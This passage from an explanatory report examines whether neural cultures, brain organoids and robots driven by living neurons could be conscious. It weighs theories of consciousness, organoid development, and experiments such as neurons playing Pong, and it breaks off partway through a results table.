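Type B theorists and computational functionalists may also both be right, if consciousness requires a certain kind of information processing that only living tissue can carry out. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel draws a partly similar distinction between two forms of biological naturalism. On the first, computers of familiar kinds cannot reach the functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism. He finds neither form entirely compelling.

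Biological naturalists have several answers. Many can accept the Type B description. Cao and Godfrey-Smith deny that a chip could do everything a neuron does, so the patient with the perfect chip is not a problem for them. They still have to show that the differences between chips and neurons matter for consciousness.

A Type A theorist can point out that the difficulty affects both sides. If the patient with the chip would say "I'm conscious" whether or not it was true, the statement isn't evidence for functionalism either. Klatzmann and Doerig could answer that scientists normally take reports at face value, and that doubting them only when an implant is involved is arbitrary. The Type A theorist will reply that it isn't arbitrary, because the implant is what has changed. It is hard to see what observation could settle this. Klatzmann and Doerig concede that Type A could be true, but they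 object that nobody could ever gather scientific evidence for it.

People who have to act without a test for consciousness may still want to estimate its probability. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, propose a way to do so in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). They sort theories by the level of description each considers relevant, from outward behaviour through computation and causal structure to the organism and its surroundings. They treat requirements for a particular material as constraints that apply across these levels. When they applied the method to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on their assumptions. They warn against reading this as a measured range. An estimate for a neural culture would also depend heavily on the choice of theory, but different theories would favour it. A culture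 has almost no behaviour of its own, and theories based on causal structure or living cells would raise its probability most.

A culture is harder to test than the patient with the chip because it gives no reports of experience. Researchers would have to find the relevant biological feature in people, who can say what they experience, and then look for it in the dish. Lane, for example, proposes that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disrupting particular processes in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. If volunteers lost awareness exactly when researchers selectively disrupted those processes, the result would support a role for mitochondria in human consciousness. Cultured neurons have mitochondria too, but so do liver cells, and a feature that people need in order to be conscious may not be enough without the rest of what a brain provides.

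## What nerve tissue may need besides being alive

Most of the nerve tissue in a human body doesn't seem to produce experience on its own. If an accident severs someone's spinal cord, the part below the injury stays alive and can still make a leg pull away from a pinprick. The person feels nothing in the leg, and hardly anyone thinks the cord itself feels anything.

The cerebellum is a more striking case because it contains more neurons than any other part of the brain. It lies at the back of the brain and helps to coordinate movement. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) puts the number of neurons at 69 billion, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Birch finds no evidence that the cerebellum generates conscious experience and strong evidence that it doesn't. If he is right, anyone who looked for the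 seat of consciousness by counting neurons would choose the wrong part of the brain.

Some of that evidence comes from people born without a cerebellum. Birch cites a 2014 report on one of them, a woman in her twenties who walked unsteadily and slurred her speech but understood what people said to her. He says the condition is compatible with otherwise normal cognitive development. He may be overstating this a little, since some neurologists link cerebellar damage to problems with planning and emotion. But nobody doubts that such patients are conscious.

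The case shows only that a person can be conscious without a cerebellum. A cerebellum might still have experience of its own that never reaches the parts of the brain that produce speech. No evidence supports that idea, but it is hard to refute. The same difficulty arises with neurons in a dish, which can't report anything either.

The usual explanation for the difference is wiring. Areas of the cortex send signals back and forth, while the cerebellum consists of many similar strips that work in parallel and exchange few signals. If that is right, 69 billion living human neurons can be active for a lifetime without producing experience, and the fact that a robot's controller is made of neurons is very little evidence that the robot is sentient.

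There are three ways to argue that a particular piece of nerve tissue might be conscious anyway: pointing to its similarity to an animal that probably is conscious, applying a theory of how brains produce consciousness, or appealing to a general philosophical doctrine about mind and matter.

Panpsychism, the last of these, leads most quickly to a yes. Panpsychists hold that the basic constituents of matter have some very simple form of experience. On this view, a neural culture must contain experience, but so must a kidney grown in a dish. Like Lane's proposal about single cells, panpsychism leaves open whether these simple experiences combine into a single subject, so a panpsychist still has to compare the tissue with animals or turn to a theory of the brain.

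### Why a culture with a fly's neurons is not like a fly

Birch is unpersuaded by the common argument that organoids are too small to be sentient. A honeybee has only about a million neurons, and he thinks the evidence about bees is strong enough to take their sentience seriously. Some organoids had reached a similar size by 2024. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure for typical organoids, tens of millions of neurons.

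| System | Neurons, roughly | Arrangement | Senses and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading robot's culture | 100,000 to 150,000 | A thin mat that formed after enzymes had separated the cells | One sonar reading, by way of a program; wheels |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Inherited circuits, much the same in every fly | Eyes, antennae, taste, touch; a living body |
| Culture in a CL1 | 200,000 | A thin layer on a chip | Whatever the customer's program supplies |
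| Honeybee | 1 million | Inherited circuits | Full set of senses; a living body |
| Large brain organoid | 1 million to tens of millions | Some layers and regions, often incomplete | Usually none |
| Mouse | 70 million, about 14 million of them in the cortex | A complete mammalian brain | Full set of senses; a living body |
| Human | 86 billion | A complete human brain | Full set of senses; a living body |

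A fly's neurons are arranged for particular jobs. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of one fly's brain showing about 50 million connections and more than 8,000 types of neuron. The Reading culture has about as many neurons as that brain, but separating them destroyed the arrangement they had in the rat's cortex, and they then connected with whichever cells were within reach.

A fly's brain also receives more varied sensory input than the Reading culture did. Each of the fly's eyes has hundreds of facets, and its antennae respond to smells, sound and wind, while the culture received only the pulses from one sonar. The fly's brain also controls when the animal eats and sleeps, which the culture never had to do.

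The bee is a reasonable candidate for sentience, then, because of its brain's structure. Some biologists think that the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain, does what the midbrain does in vertebrates, and Birch thinks this view deserves to be taken seriously. A culture of a million neurons would have as many as a bee but nothing like a central complex, so the reasons for thinking that bees feel something wouldn't apply to it.

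### What four theories ask of tissue

Scientists disagree about which structures matter, and the main theories make quite different demands on a piece of tissue.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed **global workspace theory**, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others have developed it into an account of the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes, such as recognising a face or finding a word, run at the same time without consciousness. They compete for a workspace that can hold very little information. The winning information becomes conscious by being broadcast to all the other processes, which lets the person remember it, talk about it and act on it. To be conscious under this theory, nerve tissue would need parts that do different jobs, long connections between them, and a way of selecting what to share.

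The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed **recurrent processing theory** mainly for vision. Signals first sweep forward through the visual cortex, from areas that respond to features such as edges to areas that respond to whole objects. Lamme holds that this sweep is unconscious, and that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the exchange binds the separate features into a single object. The theory therefore requires both feedback loops and features for them to bind.

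**Higher-order theories** hold that a perception is conscious only if the system also represents itself as having it. In Hakwan Lau's version, a mechanism checks activity in sensory areas and judges whether it reflects the outside world, comes from imagination, or is noise. Under these theories, nerve tissue would need both perceptions and something that keeps track of them.

**Midbrain theories** concern feeling more directly. In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker argued that basic consciousness doesn't require a cortex. The midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, combines information about an animal's surroundings and its bodily needs to select the animal's next action. Part of Merker's evidence came from children born with fluid in place of most of their cortex. They wake and sleep, and they smile or cry appropriately in response to events around them.

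The first three theories are about experience of any kind, so tissue that met their demands might still not be sentient.

Birch notes that supporters of all these theories agree that no human is sentient without a working brainstem. Midbrain theorists think the top of the brainstem produces feeling. Others think the brainstem keeps the cortex awake but that experience arises elsewhere. This agreement is why doctors may take organs from brain-dead donors. Doctors test for brain death by checking for a permanent loss of brainstem function, and some of the patient's neurons may still be alive.

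### The theories applied to cultures and organoids

The table applies each theory to four kinds of tissue. Its conclusions about the robot are inferences, since the theorists were writing about brains. An organoid usually resembles a single brain region, most often the cortex, but researchers can grow organoids of different regions separately and fuse them into an assembloid.

| Theory | Flat culture | Cortical organoid | Joined organoids | Culture in a robot's control loop |
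|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No: it has no specialised parts to share information | Unlikely: it imitates only one region | Possible later: regions can connect, but would also have to select and share information | No: the programs supply an input and an output, but no more specialised parts |
| Recurrent processing | In part: it has loops, but no features to bind | In part: it has loops and some layers, but no sensory input | More plausible, especially with light-sensitive tissue attached | In part: a signal reaches the loops, but a single sonar reading leaves nothing to bind |
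| Higher-order | No: there is no sign of a mechanism that tracks its states | No, for the same reason | No, unless such a mechanism develops | No: the decoder tracks the cells, but only by counting spikes |
| Midbrain | No: cells from the cortex are the wrong tissue | No: it has no midbrain | A serious possibility if it includes a working brainstem | No: it has no midbrain, and the robot has no bodily needs |

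Integrated information theory, which asks only for the right causal loops, is more generous to all four.

Whether nerve tissue satisfies global workspace theory depends on what counts as a broadcast. Wood and colleagues argue that signals already spread widely through the networks in organoids, and that this will make it harder to deny them consciousness as the networks develop. Bursts in flat cultures spread widely too, but so does the synchronised activity in a generalised epileptic seizure, which reaches most of the brain while the patient loses consciousness. A signal that sets off every cell in much the same way doesn't pass information processed in one part of the network to the others. Wood and colleagues also limit their claim to organoids with several regions, and accept that a single-region organoid may lack the integrated structure that some theories require.

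The most promising tissue for a workspace is therefore an assembloid or an "unguided" organoid, which researchers allow to form several regions by itself. Unguided organoids are sometimes called whole-brain organoids, but they can contain many of the brain's parts without arranging them as a brain does. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, describe how cell types appear in random places and proportions, the same region may form twice, and other regions may be missing.

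Birch points out that cortical organoids reverse the usual positions in the debate about animals. Theorists who think the midbrain is essential for feeling are generally the most willing to believe that fish or insects feel, while those who stress the cortex are more doubtful. A cortical organoid has the kind of tissue that cortex theorists care about but no midbrain, so midbrain theorists have the least reason to worry about it.

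Birch proposes a "brainstem rule", under which we should treat sentience as a serious possibility in any organoid, however small, that has a functioning brainstem that controls arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would also count. He claims only that at least one credible theory implies such an organoid could be sentient.

Annie Kathuria, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, has already joined a brainstem organoid to organoids of other kinds, in work published in July 2025 and described in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*. The resulting multi-region organoid is the size of a small blueberry, and she calls it a rudimentary model of a fetal brain. But Birch's rule requires sleep-wake cycles, and tissue that resembles a brainstem does not necessarily produce them.

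Croxford and Bayne think that even a functioning midbrain might not be enough. They criticise an earlier paper by Birch and Heather Browning for reading Merker as saying that midbrain tissue produces consciousness by itself. In their view, Merker's theory requires the midbrain to combine information about the body with information about the surroundings, and an isolated organoid has neither. If they are right, an organoid could satisfy the brainstem rule without meeting the conditions of Merker's theory. But Birch could reply that his rule is meant to identify tissue that deserves caution, and that scientists might be wrong about what the midbrain contributes.

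### The case against organoid consciousness

The philosophers James Croxford and Tim Bayne argue that organoids cut off from all sensory input and movement are not plausible candidates for consciousness. A review they cite counted 22 brain-based theories of consciousness, and none has general support. So instead of relying on one theory, they propose two conditions that they think most theorists should accept.

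The first is that a brain has a real chance of supporting consciousness only if it has had a body and interacted with the world. Genes lay down a rough set of connections, and use then strengthens some and removes others. For example, people born with cataracts in both eyes have lasting trouble seeing shapes if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten, whereas adults who develop cataracts late in life see normally as soon as their lenses are clear, even after decades of clouded vision. An isolated organoid never receives any of this shaping.

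Croxford and Bayne argue that dreams are not a counterexample. A dreaming brain is conscious while largely cut off from the world, but every brain known to dream has already spent a long time in a body. They compare consciousness to reading. We can imagine a creature that could read without ever having seen text, but everyone who can read has had a lot of practice with words.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody has studied a complete brain that grew without a body, so every known conscious brain may have had a body only because every known brain has. Croxford and Bayne accept that disembodied consciousness is conceivable and say that their argument shifts the burden of proof. Birch is less willing to rely on the point. He observes that if we removed the rest of a person's body and left the brain and brainstem working, we couldn't be confident that sentience had gone. An organoid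 with a functioning brainstem would be a similar kind of system, built up instead of stripped down. They disagree partly about what is likely to grow in a dish, and experiments could eventually provide evidence about that.

The second condition is having representations. Lamme, Merker and the workspace and higher-order theorists all assume that only a system with representations can be conscious, although they disagree about which representations matter. Croxford and Bayne add that nothing is a representation unless a system uses it as one. Seaweed that happens to spell "dragon" on a beach isn't a word until someone treats it as one. Similarly, part of an organoid could look like the map of the body in a human cortex without representing a body, just as a 3D-printed plastic copy could. Croxford and Bayne think it very unlikely that anything in today's isolated organoids uses their activity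 as a representation.

One could object that in a person, too, only other neurons, muscles and glands use a neuron's signals. The difference is presumably that a person's signals eventually guide a body through a world. If so, the second condition depends on much the same facts as the first and isn't an entirely independent reason for doubt.

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, told Undark that organoids aren't large enough to be brains and, more importantly, "don't have the right architecture". In an earlier debate that Wood and colleagues summarise, he listed missing parts including a symmetrical cortex with distinct lobes, a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

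Some items on Greely's list matter more than others. People can be conscious without a cerebellum, so its absence from an organoid is no evidence against consciousness. The hippocampus is needed for forming new memories of events, but patients who have lost it on both sides still see, feel and talk. The absence of a working brainstem matters much more. The list shows convincingly that organoids aren't brains, but we still need a theory of which missing parts consciousness requires.

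### The reply that the dismissal is premature

Wood and colleagues object to the confidence with which many scientists have ruled out consciousness in organoids, particularly in statements about the future. Their main argument is about natural development:

1. Once researchers have started an organoid off, its cells largely organise themselves, following the same genetic programme as a developing human brain.
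2. In a human being, that programme leads to consciousness.
3. Organoids already show early forms of the networks that scientists associate with consciousness.
4. Engineers are removing the obstacles to further growth, such as the lack of blood vessels.
5. Sceptics therefore need to explain why consciousness alone would fail to appear while other brain functions develop.

Wood and colleagues add that sceptics are in an awkward position. Researchers value organoids because they reproduce the development of the human brain, but many of the same researchers deny that organoids could reproduce consciousness, the best-known result of that development. Wood and colleagues also point out that scientists once doubted whether the central nervous system could develop outside an embryo, until work with organoids showed that it could.

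The argument works well against anyone who says that organoids could never be conscious, but it is a weaker reason to expect that they will be, because the second step leaves out part of human development. The genetic programme runs in a fetus with a body and then in a baby with eyes and ears, and the cataract patients show that some abilities don't develop fully when sensory input is missing. The early networks in the third step are also less developed than they sound. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that although organoids have markers of regions such as the prefrontal cortex, these are scattered and lack the layers and large-scale structure of the real regions.

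Wood and colleagues compare brain organoids with heart organoids, which start to beat when they are mature enough. Single heart muscle cells already beat, but pumping blood depends on how the whole organ is built. Consciousness seems to be more like pumping than beating, since the cerebellum has so many neurons and apparently no experience.

If we don't understand consciousness well enough to rule it out confidently, we can't confidently predict it from partial resemblances either. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that mature networks might be "empty houses", with the right organisation but no experience. Croxford and Bayne don't claim to have proved that isolated organoids are unconscious. The remaining dispute is largely over whether a possibility no one can exclude is worth worrying about before there is positive evidence for it.

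### Organoids that lived for five years

Wood and colleagues expected organoids to live longer and mature further, and within a year both had happened. Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues (2026), in *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years*, kept human brain organoids alive for more than five years. Harvard Medical School's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record* (2026) says this is three times the previous record. Some reports mention seven years because, according to Scientific American, the team kept some organoids alive for another two years after submitting the paper.

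The organoids aged much as a human brain does. Chemical tags called methyl groups build up on DNA over a lifetime in a pattern scientists use to estimate age. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that such methods, based on samples of developing human cortex, reliably predicted the organoids' ages. Their gene activity also came to resemble that of brains after birth.

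Paola Arlotta, who led the work, and her colleagues then tested whether the cells themselves kept track of time. They mixed cells from older and younger organoids to make new organoids. Nature Asia reports that the older progenitors, the cells from which neurons develop, skipped the early stages and produced mature types of neuron in two weeks instead of the usual two months. So the cells had kept some record of their age, even in new surroundings.

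Gordon and colleagues' *Long-term maturation of human cortical organoids matches key early postnatal transitions* (2021) had already found that organoids reached stages typical of the period after birth at 250 to 300 days old. Wood and colleagues' estimate that the most advanced organoids match a 24-week fetus in gene activity therefore looks too low. They chose that comparison because connections between the thalamus and the cortex form in a fetus between 24 and 28 weeks, and may be necessary for conscious pain.

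But an organoid's cells can mature without the tissue developing the wiring of a whole brain. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, passes sensory signals to the cortex. An organoid made only of cortex has no thalamus, so it can't form connections with one however mature its cells become. A five-year-old organoid also differs from the brain of a five-year-old child, who has spent those years seeing, moving and learning to talk.

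The results do weaken the argument that brain tissue grown outside the body cannot be conscious because its cells are immature. Arlotta said that before this work nobody knew how far human brain tissue could mature outside the head, and many changes inside the cells turned out not to need a body. The results do not undermine the condition that Croxford and Bayne propose, because it concerns how experience shapes connections. ScienceAlert also reports that fragile neurons essential to major brain functions gradually declined, although keeping the cells active helped to preserve them.

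Some public descriptions could mislead readers about what the organoids did. Harvard Medical School says that they "retained memories of their own histories", and ScienceAlert claims in a headline that they can "experience" the passage of time. The researchers found a chemical record in the cells. A tree's rings record its age, but we don't conclude that the tree remembers or experiences the years.

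### What a robot body adds

Croxford and Bayne exclude robots from their argument. They say that an organoid connected to a robot or computer need not violate either of their conditions, and that there may be a strong case for caution about such systems. So a robot body can remove two objections to consciousness, but it may not do so for every robot with neurons in its control loop, and removing them doesn't make a robot likely to be conscious.

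The Reading robot does poorly on the first condition. Its culture developed without sensory input. Connecting it to a sonar for the length of a trial gave it some contact with the world, but very little of the long shaping by experience that Croxford and Bayne have in mind. A culture that received many kinds of input from its first days, including the consequences of its own activity, would meet the condition much better.

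The robot does better on the second condition, having representations, but this proves little. A pulse from the encoder reliably indicated a wall, and the wheels turned when the culture responded, so one could say that the system used the signal to represent a wall. The simple electronic circuit that the Reading team substituted for the culture met the condition just as well. Croxford and Bayne think that laptops and self-driving cars have representations more clearly than isolated organoids do. Representations are supposed to be necessary for consciousness, but plenty of machines have them without anyone thinking that those machines feel anything.

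Connecting a flat culture to a robot body does not by itself make the culture a stronger candidate for sentience under any of the four theories. The body would have to change the tissue, for instance by helping it to form specialised parts that exchange information. An engineer could also program a workspace or a monitoring mechanism into the encoder and decoder. A functionalist might then consider the whole robot a stronger candidate, but only because of the software, and the cells would be no stronger a candidate than before.

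Midbrain theories give the most reason to look closely at the lamprey robot of 2000, because its controller was a brainstem with its natural wiring. The experiment used only circuits for balance and orientation, which is far less than Merker requires, and nothing suggests that the isolated brainstem still cycled between sleep and waking. But Birch imagines researchers one day connecting the whole living brainstem of a mouse to a human organoid. He thinks we should regard such a system as possibly sentient even without a body, because it could have the same midbrain mechanisms that lead us to take sentience seriously in children born without most of their cortex. If someone then connected it to a robot, the concern would come from the brainstem and would remain when the robot was switched off.

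## What behaviour shows, and how to rule out clever programming

Nobody can observe another person's experience. When a friend burns a hand, shouts and holds it under the tap, we infer pain, partly because we behave that way when we are in pain and partly because the friend has the same kind of body. Philosophers call the question of what justifies this inference the problem of other minds. It rarely matters in practice among people, since nobody seriously doubts the friend's pain, but it does matter when the body is a dish of cells and a program produces the behaviour.

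Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, point out that every claim about a mental state, even in humans, rests on indirect measures such as speech, movement or brain scans. They want scientists to apply the same behavioural standard to every system, whatever it is made of. They use "sentience" to mean subjective experience in general, which this report calls phenomenal consciousness. Their proposal guards against prejudice, but the same behaviour can have different causes in different systems, and then it isn't equally good evidence in all of them.

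### Turing's test and the gaming problem

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing meant this to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague. A critic had objected that no machine could really feel pleasure or grief. Turing replied that by that standard we couldn't know that other people think either, and that we rely on the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

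Machines can now pass the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Few people concluded that GPT-4.5 had feelings. Searle's Chinese room had already given one reason to doubt that fluent answers require understanding, and the way language models learn gives another.

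A language model learns by predicting text, most of it written by people, including diaries, novels, medical forums and millions of descriptions of what pain is like. A model that has learned to predict such text will describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. Birch and another philosopher, Kristin Andrews, named this the gaming problem in 2023. A marker is an observable feature that raises the probability of sentience without proving it. A system can "game" a marker, without intending to deceive, if its training or design reproduces the marker directly.

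Bayes's rule shows how this weakens the evidence:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × P(marker if sentient) / P(marker if not sentient)**

To use invented figures, suppose that 80 per cent of sentient animals would guard a wound, but only 20 per cent of non-sentient ones would. Seeing an animal guard a wound would then multiply the odds that it is sentient by four. Now suppose that a language model would write "that hurts" in 95 per cent of suitable conversations whether or not it was sentient. Reading that sentence would not change the odds that the model is sentient. A denial is no better as evidence, because companies can also train their models to say that they feel nothing.

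Recent research has therefore looked at whether a model's statements about itself depend on what is happening inside it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of internal activity for a concept, inserted it while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best models detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials, and almost never claimed to notice one when he had inserted nothing. The models could not have learned from human text which concept he had chosen, so copying doesn't explain the correct answers. Lindsey cautioned that the result does not establish phenomenal consciousness, since a system could monitor its own states without experiencing them.

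Such results can be hard to interpret. In a second study from 2025, Cameron Berg and colleagues identified internal features of a language model associated with deception and role play. When they suppressed these features, the model claimed to have experiences more often. The model may have been more honest, or the features may also help to produce the denials it had learned in training, so that suppressing them merely let more human-sounding text through. The method that Chandaria and colleagues proposed in 2026 doesn't rely on behaviour alone either.

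### Why neurons in a dish face a different problem

A neural culture hasn't been trained on human writing, so it can't repeat a novelist's description of toothache. It therefore avoids the gaming problem in the form that affects language models. If a culture did something that only makes sense as a response to pain, imitation couldn't explain it.

But a culture does very little that anyone could recognise as a response to pain. Suppose an engineer fits the Reading robot with a loudspeaker and a decoder that plays a yelp whenever the firing rate doubles. The robot would sound distressed to visitors, but the engineer chose both the sound and its trigger. If the engineer used a language model to turn the firing into sentences, the original gaming problem would return, and a moving account of the culture's life would be evidence about the language model's training.

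Skilled behaviour is similarly hard to interpret. When a robot with neurons in its control loop avoids a wall, the encoder, the decoder or the feedback rule could be responsible. The tissue might only relay a signal, or might not even do that. Experiments with games are the best way to study this problem because researchers can compare scores with and without living cells.

### Neurons that played Pong

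*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which cultures of neurons controlled the paddle in a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. Some cultures had about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, and others had about a million human cells grown from stem cells. The chip had about 26,000 electrodes. The system recorded from 1,024 of them and stimulated the cells through eight.

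The game ran as follows:

1. One of the eight electrodes delivered pulses, and its position indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle. The pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached.
2. Every hundredth of a second, a program counted spikes in two "motor" regions of the culture. The paddle moved up if one region was more active and down if the other was. The program also corrected for differences in how active the two regions normally were.
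3. If the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. This was the predictable feedback.
4. If the paddle missed, the electrodes delivered four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the voltage. This was the unpredictable feedback. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

The researchers converted the stimulation and the cells' responses into a picture of the game, according to Scientific American, but the neurons never saw a ball or a paddle.

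The feedback included no reward in the usual engineering sense. Kagan and colleagues based it on the free energy principle, a theory developed by one of them, neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this theory, any self-organising system tends to reduce the gap between the input it predicts and the input it gets. If the theory applies to cultured neurons, they should change their activity in ways that make random pulses less frequent, which in this game means hitting the ball. Kagan and colleagues also offered a more ordinary explanation, in which regular pulses stabilise the connections that were active before a hit and random pulses disrupt those active before a miss. Neither explanation requires the random pulses to feel unpleasant.

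The main experiment compared cultures with three controls over 399 sessions of about 20 minutes. One control was a chip with nutrient liquid but no cells. In another, living neurons moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. In the last, computer-generated noise moved the paddle. The table gives the average rally length, the number of hits before a miss.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | First 5 minutes | Rest of session |
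|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| A chip with no cells | 80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Neurons with no information about the ball | 42 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Computer-generated noise | 38 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Only the two groups of neurons that received the full game improved. Kagan and colleagues measured the differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. In the later part of the session, human neurons beat the chip without cells by 0.83, the neurons that received no information by 1.14 and the noise by 1.68. The figures for mouse neurons were 0.55, 0.82 and 1.30.

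The differences in the game were modest. A rally length of 1.13 means the human neurons hit about 53 per cent of the balls that reached them, while the chip with no cells, at 0.87, hit about 47 per cent. The human neurons also started well below the chip with no cells, so part of their improvement only brought them up to its level. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the neurons may have controlled the paddle badly at first, or explored.

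A second experiment varied the feedback and compared each culture with its own performance at rest. With the usual feedback, rallies in the later part of the session were 43 per cent longer than at rest. They were 21 per cent longer when silence replaced the pulses after a miss and no predictable pulses followed a hit, and 8 per cent longer when the ball bounced on after a miss and nothing marked the mistake. Cultures with the usual feedback outperformed those with none (Hedges' g = 0.85), and only they improved significantly during the session, so information about the ball was not enough by itself to produce significant improvement.

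Kagan and colleagues also checked some simpler explanations. Human kidney cells, which don't produce spikes, showed no learning. A more active paddle didn't explain the result either, because the computer-generated noise moved the paddle more than any other group did, but this didn't improve its performance.

A problem in Kagan and colleagues' pilot work shows how easily a program can produce apparent skill. An electrode near a stimulation site picks up the pulse, and software can mistake it for a spike. The dish then seems to respond to the ball even if it contains no cells. Kagan and colleagues suspected that this had helped their controls in the first pilot study. They wrote a filter to remove the false spikes, but it failed when the pulses became faster and more varied, so they replaced it with one that ignored all motor activity whenever the system sent a pulse. They might not have noticed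 the problem without an empty chip for comparison.

### The dispute over the word "sentience"

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", defined in the paper as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A culture that changes its firing in response to pulses and feedback can meet that definition without having any experience. A spam filter that learns from its mistakes arguably meets it too, if incoming emails count as sensory impressions.

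In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), thirty scientists, including Balci and Ben Hamed, challenged the original paper's central claim that a single layer of cortical neurons can organise itself to display "intelligent and sentient behavior" in a simulated game. They also defended the widespread negative reaction to the paper among scientists as legitimate.

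Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant to make the word "sentience" less grand. They explained that Friston's theory gives familiar words narrow technical meanings. "Surprise" is a measure of how improbable a signal is, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They rejected the charge of overselling, pointed out that the final version of their paper defines the term, and noted that researchers have counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They accepted that they had not cited some earlier work that Balci and colleagues thought they should have, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

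Given this definition, Kagan's team can't fairly be accused of claiming to have found feelings, but readers who see only the title won't know the definition. Rouleau and Levin side with Kagan's team and complain that scientists who reserve words like "sentience" for animals are gatekeeping. But they define sentience as the capacity for subjective experience, which the Pong result doesn't bear on. A reader who applied their definition to the paper's title would wrongly conclude that the experiment had found evidence of subjective experience.

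### The dispute over learning

Someone can accept that the neurons learned without calling them sentient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh with no connection to the study, called the work robust and accepted that the neurons changed their firing in response to input and feedback. She did not find this surprising, since networks in the brain do the same, and described what happened in the dish as simple circuit responses.

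There are also reasons to be cautious about the claim that the cultures learned. The 138 sessions with human neurons came from 11 cultures, and the 101 sessions with mouse neurons came from nine. The main tests treat each session as a separate observation, but sessions with the same culture probably resemble one another, so the result is less certain than the very small p-values suggest. The team also didn't assign the experiments at random, and the people running them knew which condition was which.

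Cultures seemed to start again in each new session, and Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning from one day to the next. The improvement within a session could be a short-lived change in the network, which could still count as learning, or a temporary effect of stimulation on how excitable the cells were.

The most important gap is in the feedback experiment. The amount and pattern of stimulation differed between cultures with the usual feedback and those without it, as Kagan and colleagues acknowledge. A sceptic could say that extra pulses of any kind would have helped. Ruling this out would require giving some cultures the same pulses at moments unrelated to hits and misses, a kind of test that the team recommends for future work.

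### Finding food on a grid

Zhou and colleagues gave their cultures a food-finding task on a six-by-six grid, using three pulse rates to signal the direction of the smell. The cultures earned 2 points for reaching the food and lost 0.2 for hitting a barrier. The score for other moves depended on whether the smell grew stronger or weaker.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the form of the pulses mattered a lot, so they searched for the best one. They tested 1,296 combinations of four minimum pulse rates, four maximum rates, three strengths, three pulse lengths and three values for each of two timing settings. They ran the task on 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours, in two stages. They first tested all the combinations on 16 cultures in short runs of 30 steps and kept 64. They then tested these 64 on the other ten cultures, four times each, in longer runs. Twelve settings did consistently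 better than the controls.

In the second stage, five cultures had a single run of 150 steps, and the other five had five rounds of 30 steps with two-minute rests. As a control, the team replayed recordings of spontaneous activity. With the best settings, the cultures scored 3.6 times as much as the control in the single run and 5.6 times as much over the five rounds.

The cultures also beat a deep Q-network, a small artificial neural network that learns by trial and error which move is likely to lead to the highest score. Given the same number of steps, the cultures scored 1.18 times as high as the network in the single run and 1.25 times as high over the five rounds. Zhou and colleagues had tuned the network by trying about 9,500 settings. It needed at least four times as many rounds to match the cultures, and with up to 1,000 rounds it levelled off at about three-quarters of the maximum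 score.

The comparison is limited because deep Q-networks usually need far more than 150 steps of practice. With three possible signals and three possible moves, there are only 27 fixed rules for choosing a move from the current signal, so a simple program that kept a table of which move had worked best after each signal might learn a good rule quickly. Zhou and colleagues left such programs out, arguing that they don't capture the complex way in which biological and artificial networks learn. If the cultures learned at all, the result shows that they learned faster than one kind of software, not that neurons generally learn faster than computers.

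### What choosing the best settings does to the claim

When researchers try many options and report the best, luck partly determines which ones they report. If 1,296 people each guessed the results of 30 coin tosses, we would expect about one of them to get 24 or more right. Anyone who saw only that person's answers might suspect a special talent. Having the same person guess 30 more tosses would test that suspicion.

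Zhou and colleagues did something like this in their second stage, when they tested the 64 shortlisted settings on different cultures in different sessions. They report that the learning appeared again, which makes it unlikely that the first stage selected only lucky runs. But they then chose the 12 best settings from the second stage, and their main evidence of learning comes from that stage's best-scoring runs.

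To test for learning, the researchers measured how often the agent's move matched the correct one for the signal. Random moves would be correct about 33 per cent of the time.

| Runs of five rounds | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
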